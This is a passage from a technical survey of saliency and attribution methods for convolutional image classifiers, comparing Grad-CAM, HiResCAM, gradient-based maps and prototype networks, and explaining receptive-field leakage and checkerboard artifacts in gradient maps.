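In the earlier example, a channel has activations $(2,2)$ and gradients $(1,0)$, and Grad-CAM returns $(1,1)$. HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed as a replacement, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and returns $(2,0)$. In general,

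$$L^{\text{HiRes}}_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

Averaging the gradients can also hide a change of sign. If the gradients are $(3,-1)$, their average is 1 and Grad-CAM returns $(2,2)$, while HiResCAM returns $(6,-2)$. The second position lowers the class score, but Grad-CAM marks it as evidence for the class.

In the masked network, the gradient is zero in the lower nine rows. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all 14 rows, which makes each channel's weight smaller but not zero, and then applies that weight to the lower rows too. If the lower animal activates the channel, it is highlighted in the heatmap. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients but have errors of about the same size, which suggests that the cause is the single weight per channel, however it is computed.

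Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the problem exists before training. Their theorem covers a network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, max pooling and one fully connected layer. The weights from the lower half of the pooled map are zero, and all other weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

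$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2$$

Here $h\times w$ is the size of the feature map, $h'\times w'$ is its size after pooling, and $m$ is the patch of image under the filter at $(i,j)$. The right-hand side does not depend on whether the position lies in the half that the network can use. Any patch that is not completely black has a positive expected score.

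Grad-CAM's values are never negative because its last step is a ReLU. With random weights, the weighted sum of channels is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Some unseen positions in a given network may therefore have no heat. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM can still assign heat to unseen positions, where it should return zero, and the experiment shows that this also happens after training.

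### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin's proof applies to networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then

$$S_c=b_c+\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient at each position is the weight $w^k_{ij}$, so a position's HiResCAM score equals the amount it adds to $S_c$. Before any clipping or rescaling, the scores sum to $S_c-b_c$, where the constant $b_c$ does not depend on the image.

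This equality does not hold in general for networks with several fully connected layers, or at an earlier convolutional layer. A gradient can be zero where the function has flattened out, even though the activation mattered. But if the output does not depend on a position, the gradient there is still zero, and so is the HiResCAM score. This is why HiResCAM scored 0.0 on the masked VGG network, even though the proof does not cover that network because it has several fully connected layers.

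Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of many common networks, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. These networks average each channel over all positions before their final layer, so every position in a channel has the same gradient, and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging the gradients.

The guarantee also applies to positions in the feature map, not to pixels. Draelos and Carin treat upsampling as acceptable because convolutional networks typically preserve spatial layout. In the masked network, that assumption causes the opposite error to Grad-CAM's. HiResCAM leaves 61% of the image blank, although only 24% is invisible to the network. Pixel rows 89 to 170 can influence the output through the receptive fields of the upper five feature-map rows but receive no heat.

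People may still prefer Grad-CAM's less accurate maps. Draelos and Carin asked crowd workers to compare 250 pairs of maps from a ResNet-34 variant that ended in one fully connected layer without averaging. For images of dogs, 53% of answers rated Grad-CAM's highlight as more focused on the dog, and 26% rated HiResCAM's as more focused. Workers also tended to find Grad-CAM's highlights larger and smoother. On the same network, Grad-CAM overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn object outlines, scoring 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% (shared area divided by combined area). Spreading heat over the whole object raises this score even if the model used only part of the object.

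In medicine, the spread could mislead. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and body wall. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

### Grids of disconnected images

A different construction tests more kinds of method. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged ImageNet photographs in 2×2 grids. Their score works like the energy-based pointing game, with a whole photograph in place of the bounding box: it is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph whose class the map explains. A perfect map scores 1 and an even one scores 0.25. The researchers used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and they compared three ways of connecting the grid to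 the output:

- GridPG, the grid pointing game, comes from earlier work. The network processes the whole grid and produces one score per class, with four different classes in the grid. Attribution on the wrong photograph may still be correct here. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of one dog influenced the score for the other.
- DiFull passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own classifier. No other photograph can affect the result, so attribution outside the right one must be an error. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, which catches methods that mark class features regardless of whether the classifier used them.
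- DiPart gives each photograph its own classifier but runs the convolutional layers over the whole grid. Information can cross the borders where receptive fields overlap.

Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method in each setting on VGG11 and ResNet18. They applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. This matters because Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, while gradient methods usually explain all of it, which is harder.

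On GridPG, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did poorly at the input, where positive attribution was almost as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the last layer, both were about as good as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer where people use it. Grad-CAM also did badly at the input, where it highlighted edges in all four photographs.

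The ranking changed on DiFull. Gradient methods were nearly perfect at every layer, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Rao and colleagues attribute the small errors at deeper layers to upsampling, so boundary bleeding also appears in this test. Grad-CAM at the last layer marked both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. If both photographs activate the channels equally, the one that affects the score can receive at most half the attribution. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that keeps a separate weight for each position, did not make this error.

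The problem also occurred with ResNet18, even though Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree on an ordinary ResNet. In DiFull, each classifier averages only over its own photograph, so gradients differ across the grid and Grad-CAM's single weight per channel is again wrong.

Occlusion did well on DiFull because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the class score. Its scores fell slightly at deeper layers, where the occluding square was large relative to the feature map and often straddled a border between photographs. RISE did poorly in every setting. Rao and colleagues point out that irrelevant pixels share random masks with relevant ones. The RISE formula adds to the problem because it gives a pixel with no influence the average class score over all masks instead of zero.

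DiPart gave similar results to DiFull, except that gradient methods lost some accuracy at layers closer to the input, as receptive fields began to cross the borders. None of these tests can show whether the heat within the correct photograph is in the right place.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of the study, found the same pattern across layers in seven networks. It also tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs by fixed rules. One version scored well at all depths, but the results depended heavily on the choice of rules. The method can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, and one could construct a network for which it assigns relevance to a disconnected photograph.

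### Blurring a fine map

Maps computed at the input avoid the coarse resolution that can make heat leak, but Rao and colleagues found that these maps located the right photograph much better after blurring. They smoothed Integrated Gradients maps with a Gaussian kernel $K$ pixels wide and a standard deviation of $K/4$. With $K=257$ on VGG11, the smoothed map scored higher than last-layer Grad-CAM on GridPG, even though it explained the entire network.

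The blurring kernel was wider than the 224-pixel-wide photographs, so some attribution crossed their borders and the DiFull score fell slightly. Blurring cannot improve the DiFull score of a map that is already correct, so the evidence for blurring comes from GridPG, where the right answer is less certain.

Blurring probably helps because positive and negative scores at neighbouring pixels cancel. The grid score counts only positive attribution, so noise that averages to zero still lowers the score of an unsmoothed map. A second reason is that gradient times input sums to the class score in a network without bias terms, such as Grabska-Barwińska's retrained ResNet50. Adding up the scores over a patch about as large as the receptive field therefore gives roughly what that patch contributed.

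Smoothing also made the maps' grid scores correlate more strongly with Grad-CAM's. On VGG11, the rank correlation rose from 0.34 without smoothing to 0.80 at $K=129$, then fell to 0.71 at $K=257$. On ResNet18, it rose from 0.18 to 0.63.

Smoothing gradient-times-input attributions worked on VGG11 but hardly at all on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, since it recentres activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of their contributions. The benefit also disappeared when they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation.

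### How much of the image a cell describes

The masked network's fifth row covers pixel rows 65 to 80 but can depend on pixels as far down as row 170. This mismatch is more serious the more strongly the distant pixels affect the fifth row.

The receptive field described so far is called the theoretical receptive field. As *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) notes, three 3×3 convolutions give a field 7 pixels wide. In general, $n$ layers with filters $k$ pixels wide and a stride of 1 give a width of $1+n(k-1)$. In a transformer, attention can extend the field to the whole image in one layer.

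Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the effective receptive field, the part of the theoretical field with a non-negligible influence. They measured influence by the gradient of the internal value with respect to each pixel. Central pixels have more influence because more paths connect them to the output. With three layers of 3-pixel filters and all weights equal to one, the numbers of paths from the seven pixels in a row are

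$$1,\;3,\;6,\;7,\;6,\;3,\;1$$

The middle pixel has seven times the influence of the one at the edge. In two dimensions, it has 49 times the influence of a corner pixel. As layers accumulate, the profile approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to depth, but the effective receptive field grows only with the square root of depth. For 20 layers of 3-pixel filters, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide, while about 95% of the influence along a row comes from roughly the central 15 pixels.

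Luo and colleagues proved this for simplified linear networks, including ones with random weights, and then measured trained networks. In a ResNet for labelling street scenes, the theoretical field of the deepest positions was 505×505 pixels. Training enlarged the effective field from about 100 pixels across to almost 150, but it still covered only about 7% of the theoretical area.

This gives some support to the convention of drawing a cell's score around its centre, but the block is much too small. The street-scene network shrinks its input by a factor of 16, so each cell's block is 16 pixels wide, while its effective field is about nine times wider. Sharp-edged cells make the network look more precise than it is, and interpolation does not fix this because its kernels depend on the grid spacing, not the receptive field. The effective field is also an average over many inputs, so a distant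 pixel could still matter in a particular image.

### Prototype patches in the wrong place

Some classifiers present highlighted patches as part of their reasoning. ProtoPNet learns prototypes of typical parts, such as the head of a blue jay. It compares every position in its final feature map with each prototype and bases the classification on the best matches. To show a match, the software enlarges the coarse similarity map by bicubic interpolation and draws a box around the highest-scoring pixels.

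Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, object that the box typically contains about 5% of the image, while in most networks of this type each position's theoretical receptive field covers the whole image. Among the original ProtoPNet's networks, they found the smallest average field in VGG19, at about 70% of the image. When the box shows a bird's head, the match score may therefore also depend on the branch or the sky.

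Their alternative, PixPNet, computes the exact receptive field of each position and draws the similarity score over all of it, keeping the highest score where fields overlap. To compare this map with the upsampled one, Carmichael and colleagues started with random noise and restored the image's real pixels, from hottest to coldest on each map, until the prototype's similarity score recovered. In a VGG16 cut off after its fourth pooling layer, this took 7% of the pixels with the receptive-field map and 35.5% with the upsampled map. In a VGG19 cut off at the same depth, the figures were 21.4% and 99.9%.

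Such a map is useful only if the receptive fields are small, because if every field covered the whole image, every pixel would get the same score. PixPNet therefore uses shallower networks, which are somewhat less accurate. On a standard set of bird photographs, a version with fields covering the whole image reached 81.8% accuracy, while the shortened VGG16, whose fields averaged 15.7% of the image, reached 76.4%. Theoretical receptive fields also include many pixels with almost no influence, so even these maps probably mark too large an area.

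*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tests how much the pixels outside the box can matter by altering only those pixels, using an adversarial search for the changes that most reduce the prototype's activation. If the box contained everything relevant, the activation would stay the same. In a ProtoPNet based on ResNet34, it fell by 23.7% on average. The box also moved, with its overlap with the original dropping to 76%, and classification accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

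These are worst-case changes, so they show how much outside pixels can change the score, not how much they contributed to the original one. Receptive field size seems to matter, since the activation of ProtoPNet's prototypes fell by only 7% with VGG16, which has a narrower field. But field size doesn't explain everything, because TesNet, a related classifier, lost only 3.4% with the same ResNet34 base. Sacha and colleagues suggest that TesNet's different similarity function makes it more robust.

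They also reduced the problem during training by covering random rectangles of the image with grey or noise, and by penalising the network if a prototype's similarity map changed when they hid everything outside the map's highlighted region. With both changes, the adversarial drop in ProtoPNet's activation shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 76.5%. Random covering alone reduced the drop to 5% and raised accuracy to 78.6%.

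## Checkerboard patterns in gradient maps

An input gradient already has a value for every pixel, so interpolation cannot distort it, but it can still contain a grid pattern. When the gradient passes back through layers that skip or select positions, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the image.

### How stride produces a grid

Take one row of pixels and a filter with three weights that moves two pixels at a time. Its outputs are

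$$y_j = w_0\,x_{2j} + w_1\,x_{2j+1} + w_2\,x_{2j+2}$$

Write $g_j$ for the derivative of the class score with respect to $y_j$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{2j}} = w_0\,g_j + w_2\,g_{j-1},\qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{2j+1}} = w_1\,g_j$$

When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, even-numbered pixels feed two outputs and odd-numbered pixels feed one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so with a 3×3 filter a quarter of the pixels feed four outputs, half feed two and a quarter feed one. If every weight is 1 and every output contributes equally to the score, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1 along a row and ranges from 1 to 4 in two dimensions, whatever the image shows.

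Stacking such layers makes the pattern stronger. Two in a row give the values 3, 2, 3, 1, repeating every four pixels, so in two dimensions the largest value is nine times the smallest.

*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses the term projective field for the set of outputs that an input position feeds. With a 5×5 filter and a stride of 2, some positions feed nine outputs while others feed six or four. The counts are equal only if the filter's width is a multiple of the stride, and even then a grid pattern can remain. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 2×2 filter with a stride of 2, where three weights are 1 and the fourth is −1. Each pixel feeds exactly one output, but one pixel in each 2×2 block gets a gradient of −1 and the other three get +1.

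In the three-weight example, an even $g$ produces an even gradient only if $w_0+w_2=w_1$, as with the weights (1, 2, 1). Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, give the general condition that, for a stride of 2, the filter must be equivalent to a 2×2 block of equal weights combined with some other filter. Trained filters are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, so they insert the 2×2 block as a fixed layer before each strided convolution. This removed the checkerboard completely in a small test network. It also raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 81.2% to 86.2%, but the fixed layer also blurs the features in the forward pass, so the cleaner gradient may not be what improved accuracy.

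The extreme case is a 1×1 filter with stride 2, which reads only one position in four. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such layers, which pass no gradient to three quarters of their input positions. In the standard PyTorch versions, the 1×1 layer is on a shortcut beside a branch with 3×3 filters, so the skipped positions can still get some gradient through that branch.

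### Max pooling picks one pixel

Max pooling sends the whole gradient back to the position that held the largest value. If a 2×2 window contains 5, 4.9, 3 and 1, and the incoming gradient is 1, the four positions receive gradients of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Average pooling would give each position 0.25.

The position of the largest value in each window depends on the image, so this pattern is less regular than the one from stride. But where a feature map's values increase steadily to the right, the largest value is always on the right-hand side of the window, and the pattern becomes regular stripes.

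Average pooling removes the pattern only if its window width is a multiple of the stride. With 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, it is a strided convolution with equal weights, so each input position again falls in 4, 2 or 1 windows.

### Aliasing in the forward pass

The layers that leave a grid in the gradient also cause aliasing in the forward pass, where fine detail turns into a false coarser pattern. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) splits max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum over a window at every position, and the second keeps every other result. The second step causes the aliasing because it violates the sampling theorem.

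In Zhang's example, max pooling in pairs turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one position before pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1, with no stripes. Zhang reduces this difference by blurring after taking the maximum and before subsampling. With the weights (1, 2, 1), divided by 4, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer together.

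The blur also helps in the backward pass. When the forward pass keeps every other value, the backward pass inserts zeros between the gradients, so $g, g, g$ becomes $g, 0, g, 0, g$. It then applies the same blur, and the filter (1, 2, 1)/4 turns this sequence into $g/2$ everywhere. All three filters that Zhang tested satisfy Kinoshita and Kiya's condition.

In ResNet50, the filters raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. The share of images that kept the same label after a shift rose by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Anti-aliased networks would probably still have some grid in their gradients, because max pooling still selects one position per window. Zhang also left the first strided convolution in ResNets unchanged to save computation.

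Blurring does not remove all the forward aliasing either. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that for unusual images, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing an anti-aliased network's top prediction, and suggests that the nonlinear layers may be the cause. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, explain how ReLU can cause aliasing. ReLU is closely approximated by a fourth-degree polynomial, which can multiply a signal's highest frequency by four, and the result may be higher than the grid can represent.

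### Measuring the fine detail

Muzellec and colleagues compared the frequency content of attribution maps. They took the Fourier transform of each map, averaged the amplitudes over 1,000 images, then averaged over all directions to get one curve of amplitude against frequency, which they call the Fourier signature. They summarised this curve by the slope of its best-fitting line. A slope near zero means that the maps contain a lot of fine detail. Gradient methods had more high-frequency power than methods that only alter the input, such as RISE, and Grad-CAM was in between.

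As the gradient passed back through ResNet50, its high-frequency power jumped at each downsampling step. An untrained copy of the network showed much the same jumps, so they come from the architecture. Replacing both max pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling reduced the jumps, but this does not show which of the two was responsible.

The results for VGG16 are clearer because that network downsamples only by max pooling. High-frequency power jumped at each pooling layer and fell in the convolutions that the gradient passed through next. Max pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency power than with a stride of 2 or 4. Smoothing by the convolutions may explain why, in Herdt and colleagues' ResNet34 examples, the checkerboard was strong in maps computed at hidden layers but not visible in the map for the input.

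Muzellec and colleagues then tested whether the fine detail carries information. Close to an image $x$, the gradient predicts how a small change $\varepsilon$ affects the score:

$$S_c(x+\varepsilon)-S_c(x)\;\approx\;\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Researchers removed high frequencies from the gradient and checked how much worse the prediction became. Even heavily filtered gradients did almost as well as the original, and much better than gradients replaced with zeros, random noise or their own values in shuffled order. They concluded that the high frequencies are noise.

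This conclusion depends on which changes the test uses. For example, a filter might smooth a gradient of 2, 1, 2, 1 to 1.5 everywhere. If all four pixels rise by 1, the original and filtered gradients both predict a change of 6. If only the first and third rise by 1, the true change is 4, but the filtered gradient predicts 3. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well a gradient map predicts the effect of changing individual pixels, unless $\varepsilon$ itself contains fine detail.

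### Artifact or accurate record?

The gradient is the exact derivative of the score. If it is four times as large at one pixel as at the next, a tiny change to the first pixel has four times the effect on the score as the same change to the second. On this view, smoothing away the grid introduces error. For example, a network that began with a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 would ignore three quarters of the image's pixels, so any attribution that a smoothing filter spread onto those pixels would be leakage.

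Further evidence suggests that networks depend on pixels unevenly. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* found "partially dead" pixels that contribute little to the output. These pixels seemed to help training on ordinary classification but reduced performance on a task that required detecting small perturbations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba show that an attacker who knows a layer's stride can drastically change the output by adding a faint pattern to the pixels that the layer keeps.

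In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that noisy gradients reflect sharp changes in the function a network has learned. They trained small convolutional networks with ReLU and with a smoothed version of it, and measured the average spatial frequency of the gradients. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average was 0.390 (in scaled units) with ReLU and 0.202 with the smoothed version. So ReLU adds fine detail to the gradients in addition to any grid left by downsampling.

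Their objection to smoothing applies to methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies, while averaging over perturbations suppresses them. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, a component of the score with frequency $\omega$ ends up multiplied by

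$$\omega\,e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}$$

which is largest at $\omega=1/s$. The frequency here describes how quickly the score changes as pixel values change, not how quickly the map varies across the image. The noise level therefore determines which features of the function the map displays. According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, the result explains a smoother substitute for the network. They call the difference an explanation gap and estimate it by the change in average spatial frequency. SmoothGrad's gap was 0.104 for the ReLU network and 0.005 for the smoothed one. By this definition the raw gradient always has a gap of zero, so the measure assumes that the raw gradient is right and cannot test whether it is.

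The stride grid can be called an artifact because it is fixed to pixel positions, while users want to know which parts of the image mattered. If a bird moves one pixel to the right, a pixel on its eye can go from feeding four outputs to feeding two, although the network's use of the eye may hardly have changed. Averaging over neighbouring pixels would better show a user which part of the bird mattered.

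With max pooling, the gradient also overstates the effect of removing the largest value, though it is accurate for tiny changes. In the window containing 5, 4.9, 3 and 1, gradient times input assigns 5 to the largest value and nothing to the others. But setting the largest value to zero lowers the output by only 0.1, because 4.9 takes its place. A strided convolution is linear, so its uneven weights apply to large changes too, at least in their effect on that layer's output. The grid from stride is therefore arguably more accurate than the pattern from max pooling.

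The two views predict different results in a deletion test. If the network depends more on the pixels that the grid marks, removing pixels in the order given by the raw gradient should lower the class probability faster than removing them in the order given by a smoothed gradient. If the grid is an artifact, the smoothed order should lower it at least as fast.

### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before an attribution method uses it. For each combination of network and attribution method, they tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet images and kept the one with the highest average insertion-minus-deletion score. They then measured the results on another 1,280 images. ConvNeXt in the table is a more recent convolutional network.

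| Insertion minus deletion, before → after filtering | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| RISE (no gradient to filter) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

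Across the study's seven gradient methods, the average gain was about 0.05 on each of the convolutional networks and 0.02 on the vision transformer. Filtered gradient maps are also fast to compute, taking 0.9 seconds for 100 images, while RISE took more than ten minutes.

The vision transformer has no max pooling, so its gains must have another source. Even ResNet50's gains may not come from removing the grid. In the paper's example for gradient times input, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image, which removes all detail finer than about 22 pixels, including grids that repeat every 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels. Simple smoothing might account for much of the improvement, as it seemed to for the blurred Integrated Gradients maps that Rao and colleagues tested.

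### What a tuned cut-off can prove

Because FORGrad chooses its cut-off using the same score that the table reports, a gain is close to guaranteed. The options include not filtering, so the chosen setting can't score below the original on the tuning images. Measuring the final score on new images guards against a cut-off that suits only the tuning images, but not against flaws in the score itself. Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt dropped from 0.11 to 0.07, which suggests that the choice of images can change the score by as much as some of the gains.

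Scores that were not used for tuning are more informative, and their results are mixed. One, μFidelity, hides random sets of pixels and measures whether the class score falls most for the sets with the highest attribution. Filtering barely changed the plain gradient's μFidelity, which went from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in μFidelity towards scattered maps, since randomly scattered pixels scored 0.31 and a randomly placed blob only 0.14. Filtered maps changed less when the researchers added noise to the image, but smoothing would tend to have that effect whether or not the map was right. The cut-off that maximised μFidelity often differed from the one that maximised insertion minus deletion, so there is no single frequency above which the gradient is noise.

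In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, an independent test using the same combined score, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) found smaller gains from FORGrad. The plain gradient improved from 0.294 to 0.308 and Integrated Gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. The paper labels these as ResNet50 results, but the unfiltered scores match its averages over four networks, so the gain on ResNet50 alone is unclear. In its separate ResNet50 results, the unfiltered gradient scores 0.396, more than twice the 0.18 that Muzellec and colleagues reported. The room for improvement evidently depends on the version of the network and the details of the test.

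Møller and colleagues also trained a small network to produce maps that directly maximise the insertion and deletion scores. It scored 0.607 on ResNet50, above RISE's 0.568, but 0.395 on VGG16, below RISE's 0.532. A method trained on this metric can evidently score well without repairing anything in the gradient.

Low-pass filtering is still used. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, averages over small Gaussian perturbations to suppress high-frequency artifacts, much as SmoothGrad does.

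### Removing the grid at its source

Herdt and colleagues changed the strided convolutions instead of filtering the finished gradient. They compared three methods, all of which left the network's first strided convolution alone:

- The bilinear surrogate replaces each strided convolution with an ordinary 3×3 convolution, bilinear shrinking and another 3×3 convolution. The researchers trained these replacements to reproduce the original layer's output and kept the rest of the network fixed.
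- The backward hook leaves predictions unchanged. It makes four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction, and averages them. This amounts to blurring with a 2×2 block of equal weights, the same block that Kinoshita and Kiya's condition requires.
- The forward hook runs each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averages the outputs, so it changes the predictions too.

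The table shows the effect on DeepLift's test scores. DeepLift is an attribution method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network. The scores are averages over three ImageNet networks and their hidden layers.

| Method | ResNet34 accuracy | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 73.29% | – | – |
| Bilinear surrogate | 73.12% | 2.14% better | 11.8% worse |
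| Backward hook | 73.29% | 0.84% better | 16.2% worse |
| Forward hook | 53.25% | 7.02% worse | 44.2% worse |

The surrogate almost matched the original's accuracy and produced smoother maps, with 10.5% less variation between neighbouring positions. But its deletion score was worse, as expected if the checkerboard patterns are an accurate record of the network. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided convolutions make some pixels count more than others in the original network, while the surrogate relies on them more evenly. The backward hook also worsened the deletion score, and it is the better comparison because it changes the map without changing the network.

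The pattern holds for individual methods. For DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient on ResNet34 and ResNet50, the best deletion score always came from the original network and the best insertion score from one of the smoothed versions. FORGrad had a similar effect in a version of Muzellec and colleagues' test that replaced removed pixels with noise. Filtering the plain gradient improved insertion from 0.27 to 0.37 but made deletion slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. Deletion also got worse for gradient times input, from 0.08 to 0.11, but improved slightly for Integrated Gradients, from 0.11 to 0.10.

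These results favour the view that the grid reflects a real dependence, but removing scattered pixels damages an image wherever those pixels are. In Muzellec and colleagues' control experiment, removing randomly scattered pixels gave a deletion score of 0.138 (lower is better), close to the 0.127 of a real gradient map, while removing a random blob gave 0.205. Raw gradients are more scattered than smoothed ones and may score better on deletion for that reason alone. Herdt and colleagues' maps also come from hidden layers, so each value covers a block of pixels and the test never removes exactly the positions that the grid marks.

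Shifting the raw input gradient by one pixel before running the deletion test would help separate the two explanations. The shifted map is just as scattered, but a grid that repeats every two pixels now marks the pixels it previously skipped. The deletion score should get worse if the network depends on the pixels marked originally, and stay about the same if scatter alone explains the result.

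## Gradients that mark where other examples hold their evidence

A checkerboard pattern repeats every few pixels, so averaging over small neighbourhoods can hide it. Feature leakage affects whole regions, such as the empty half of an image when other training images have the object there, so neither local averaging nor a finer grid would remove it.

### Do large gradients mark useful pixels?

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested an assumption behind most gradient maps, namely that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. Their test, DiffROAR, extends an older procedure called remove-and-retrain. They trained a network with architecture $M$ and ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient. They then made two copies of the dataset. In one, each image kept only the top $k$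 percent of its pixels, and in the other only the bottom $k$ percent, with all other pixels set to zero. Finally, they trained a new network on each copy and measured its accuracy on test images masked in the same way:

$$\text{DiffROAR}_M(\mathcal A,k)=\text{PredPower}_M(\mathcal A_k^{\text{top}})-\text{PredPower}_M(\mathcal A_k^{\text{bot}})$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the attribution method and PredPower is the new network's accuracy. A positive score supports the assumption, and a random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means a network predicts the class more accurately from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

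The researchers compared standard training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images. For each training image, an algorithm looks for the small change that most damages the prediction. A budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change.

| Dataset and network | DiffROAR, standard training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), fully connected | Positive | Positive, 10–30 points higher at $k=10\%$ |
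| Fashion MNIST (clothing), fully connected | Near zero for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), ResNet50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes), ResNet18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

Larger budgets gave higher scores on all four datasets. Three other convolutional networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points at $k=20\%$ after standard training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

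A negative DiffROAR score is good evidence that the gradient ranking poorly locates the class information. It is weaker evidence about what the original network used, since the retrained network may learn different features. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) also shows that the shape of a mask alone can reveal the class. DiffROAR does not show why a ranking fails.

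### A digit and an empty block

To look for the cause, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each BlockMNIST image stacks two 28×28 blocks. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains the same square patch of lines in every image. The digit is on top in a random half of the images.

Standard networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and setting the whole null block to zero almost never changed a prediction. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. After adversarial training, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

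The researchers suspected that gradients highlighted the null block because other images had digits in that position. They tested this with BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always on top. The null block looked the same as before, but the standard networks' gradients no longer highlighted it. The results also held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits.

Convolutional networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top learned to recognise digits only at the top, even though they apply the same filters at every position. When the researchers moved the digit to the bottom, the networks' accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, barely better than guessing.

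### A worked example with four pixels

Shrink each block to two pixels. Let the digit 0 be $(1,0)$, the digit 1 be $(0,1)$ and the null block be $(1,1)$, since it has strokes in common with both. With the top block written first, the two images of a 0 are $(1,0,1,1)$ and $(1,1,1,0)$, and the two images of a 1 are $(0,1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,0,1)$. The function

$$f(x)=x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4$$

scores 1 for both images of a 0 and −1 for both images of a 1.

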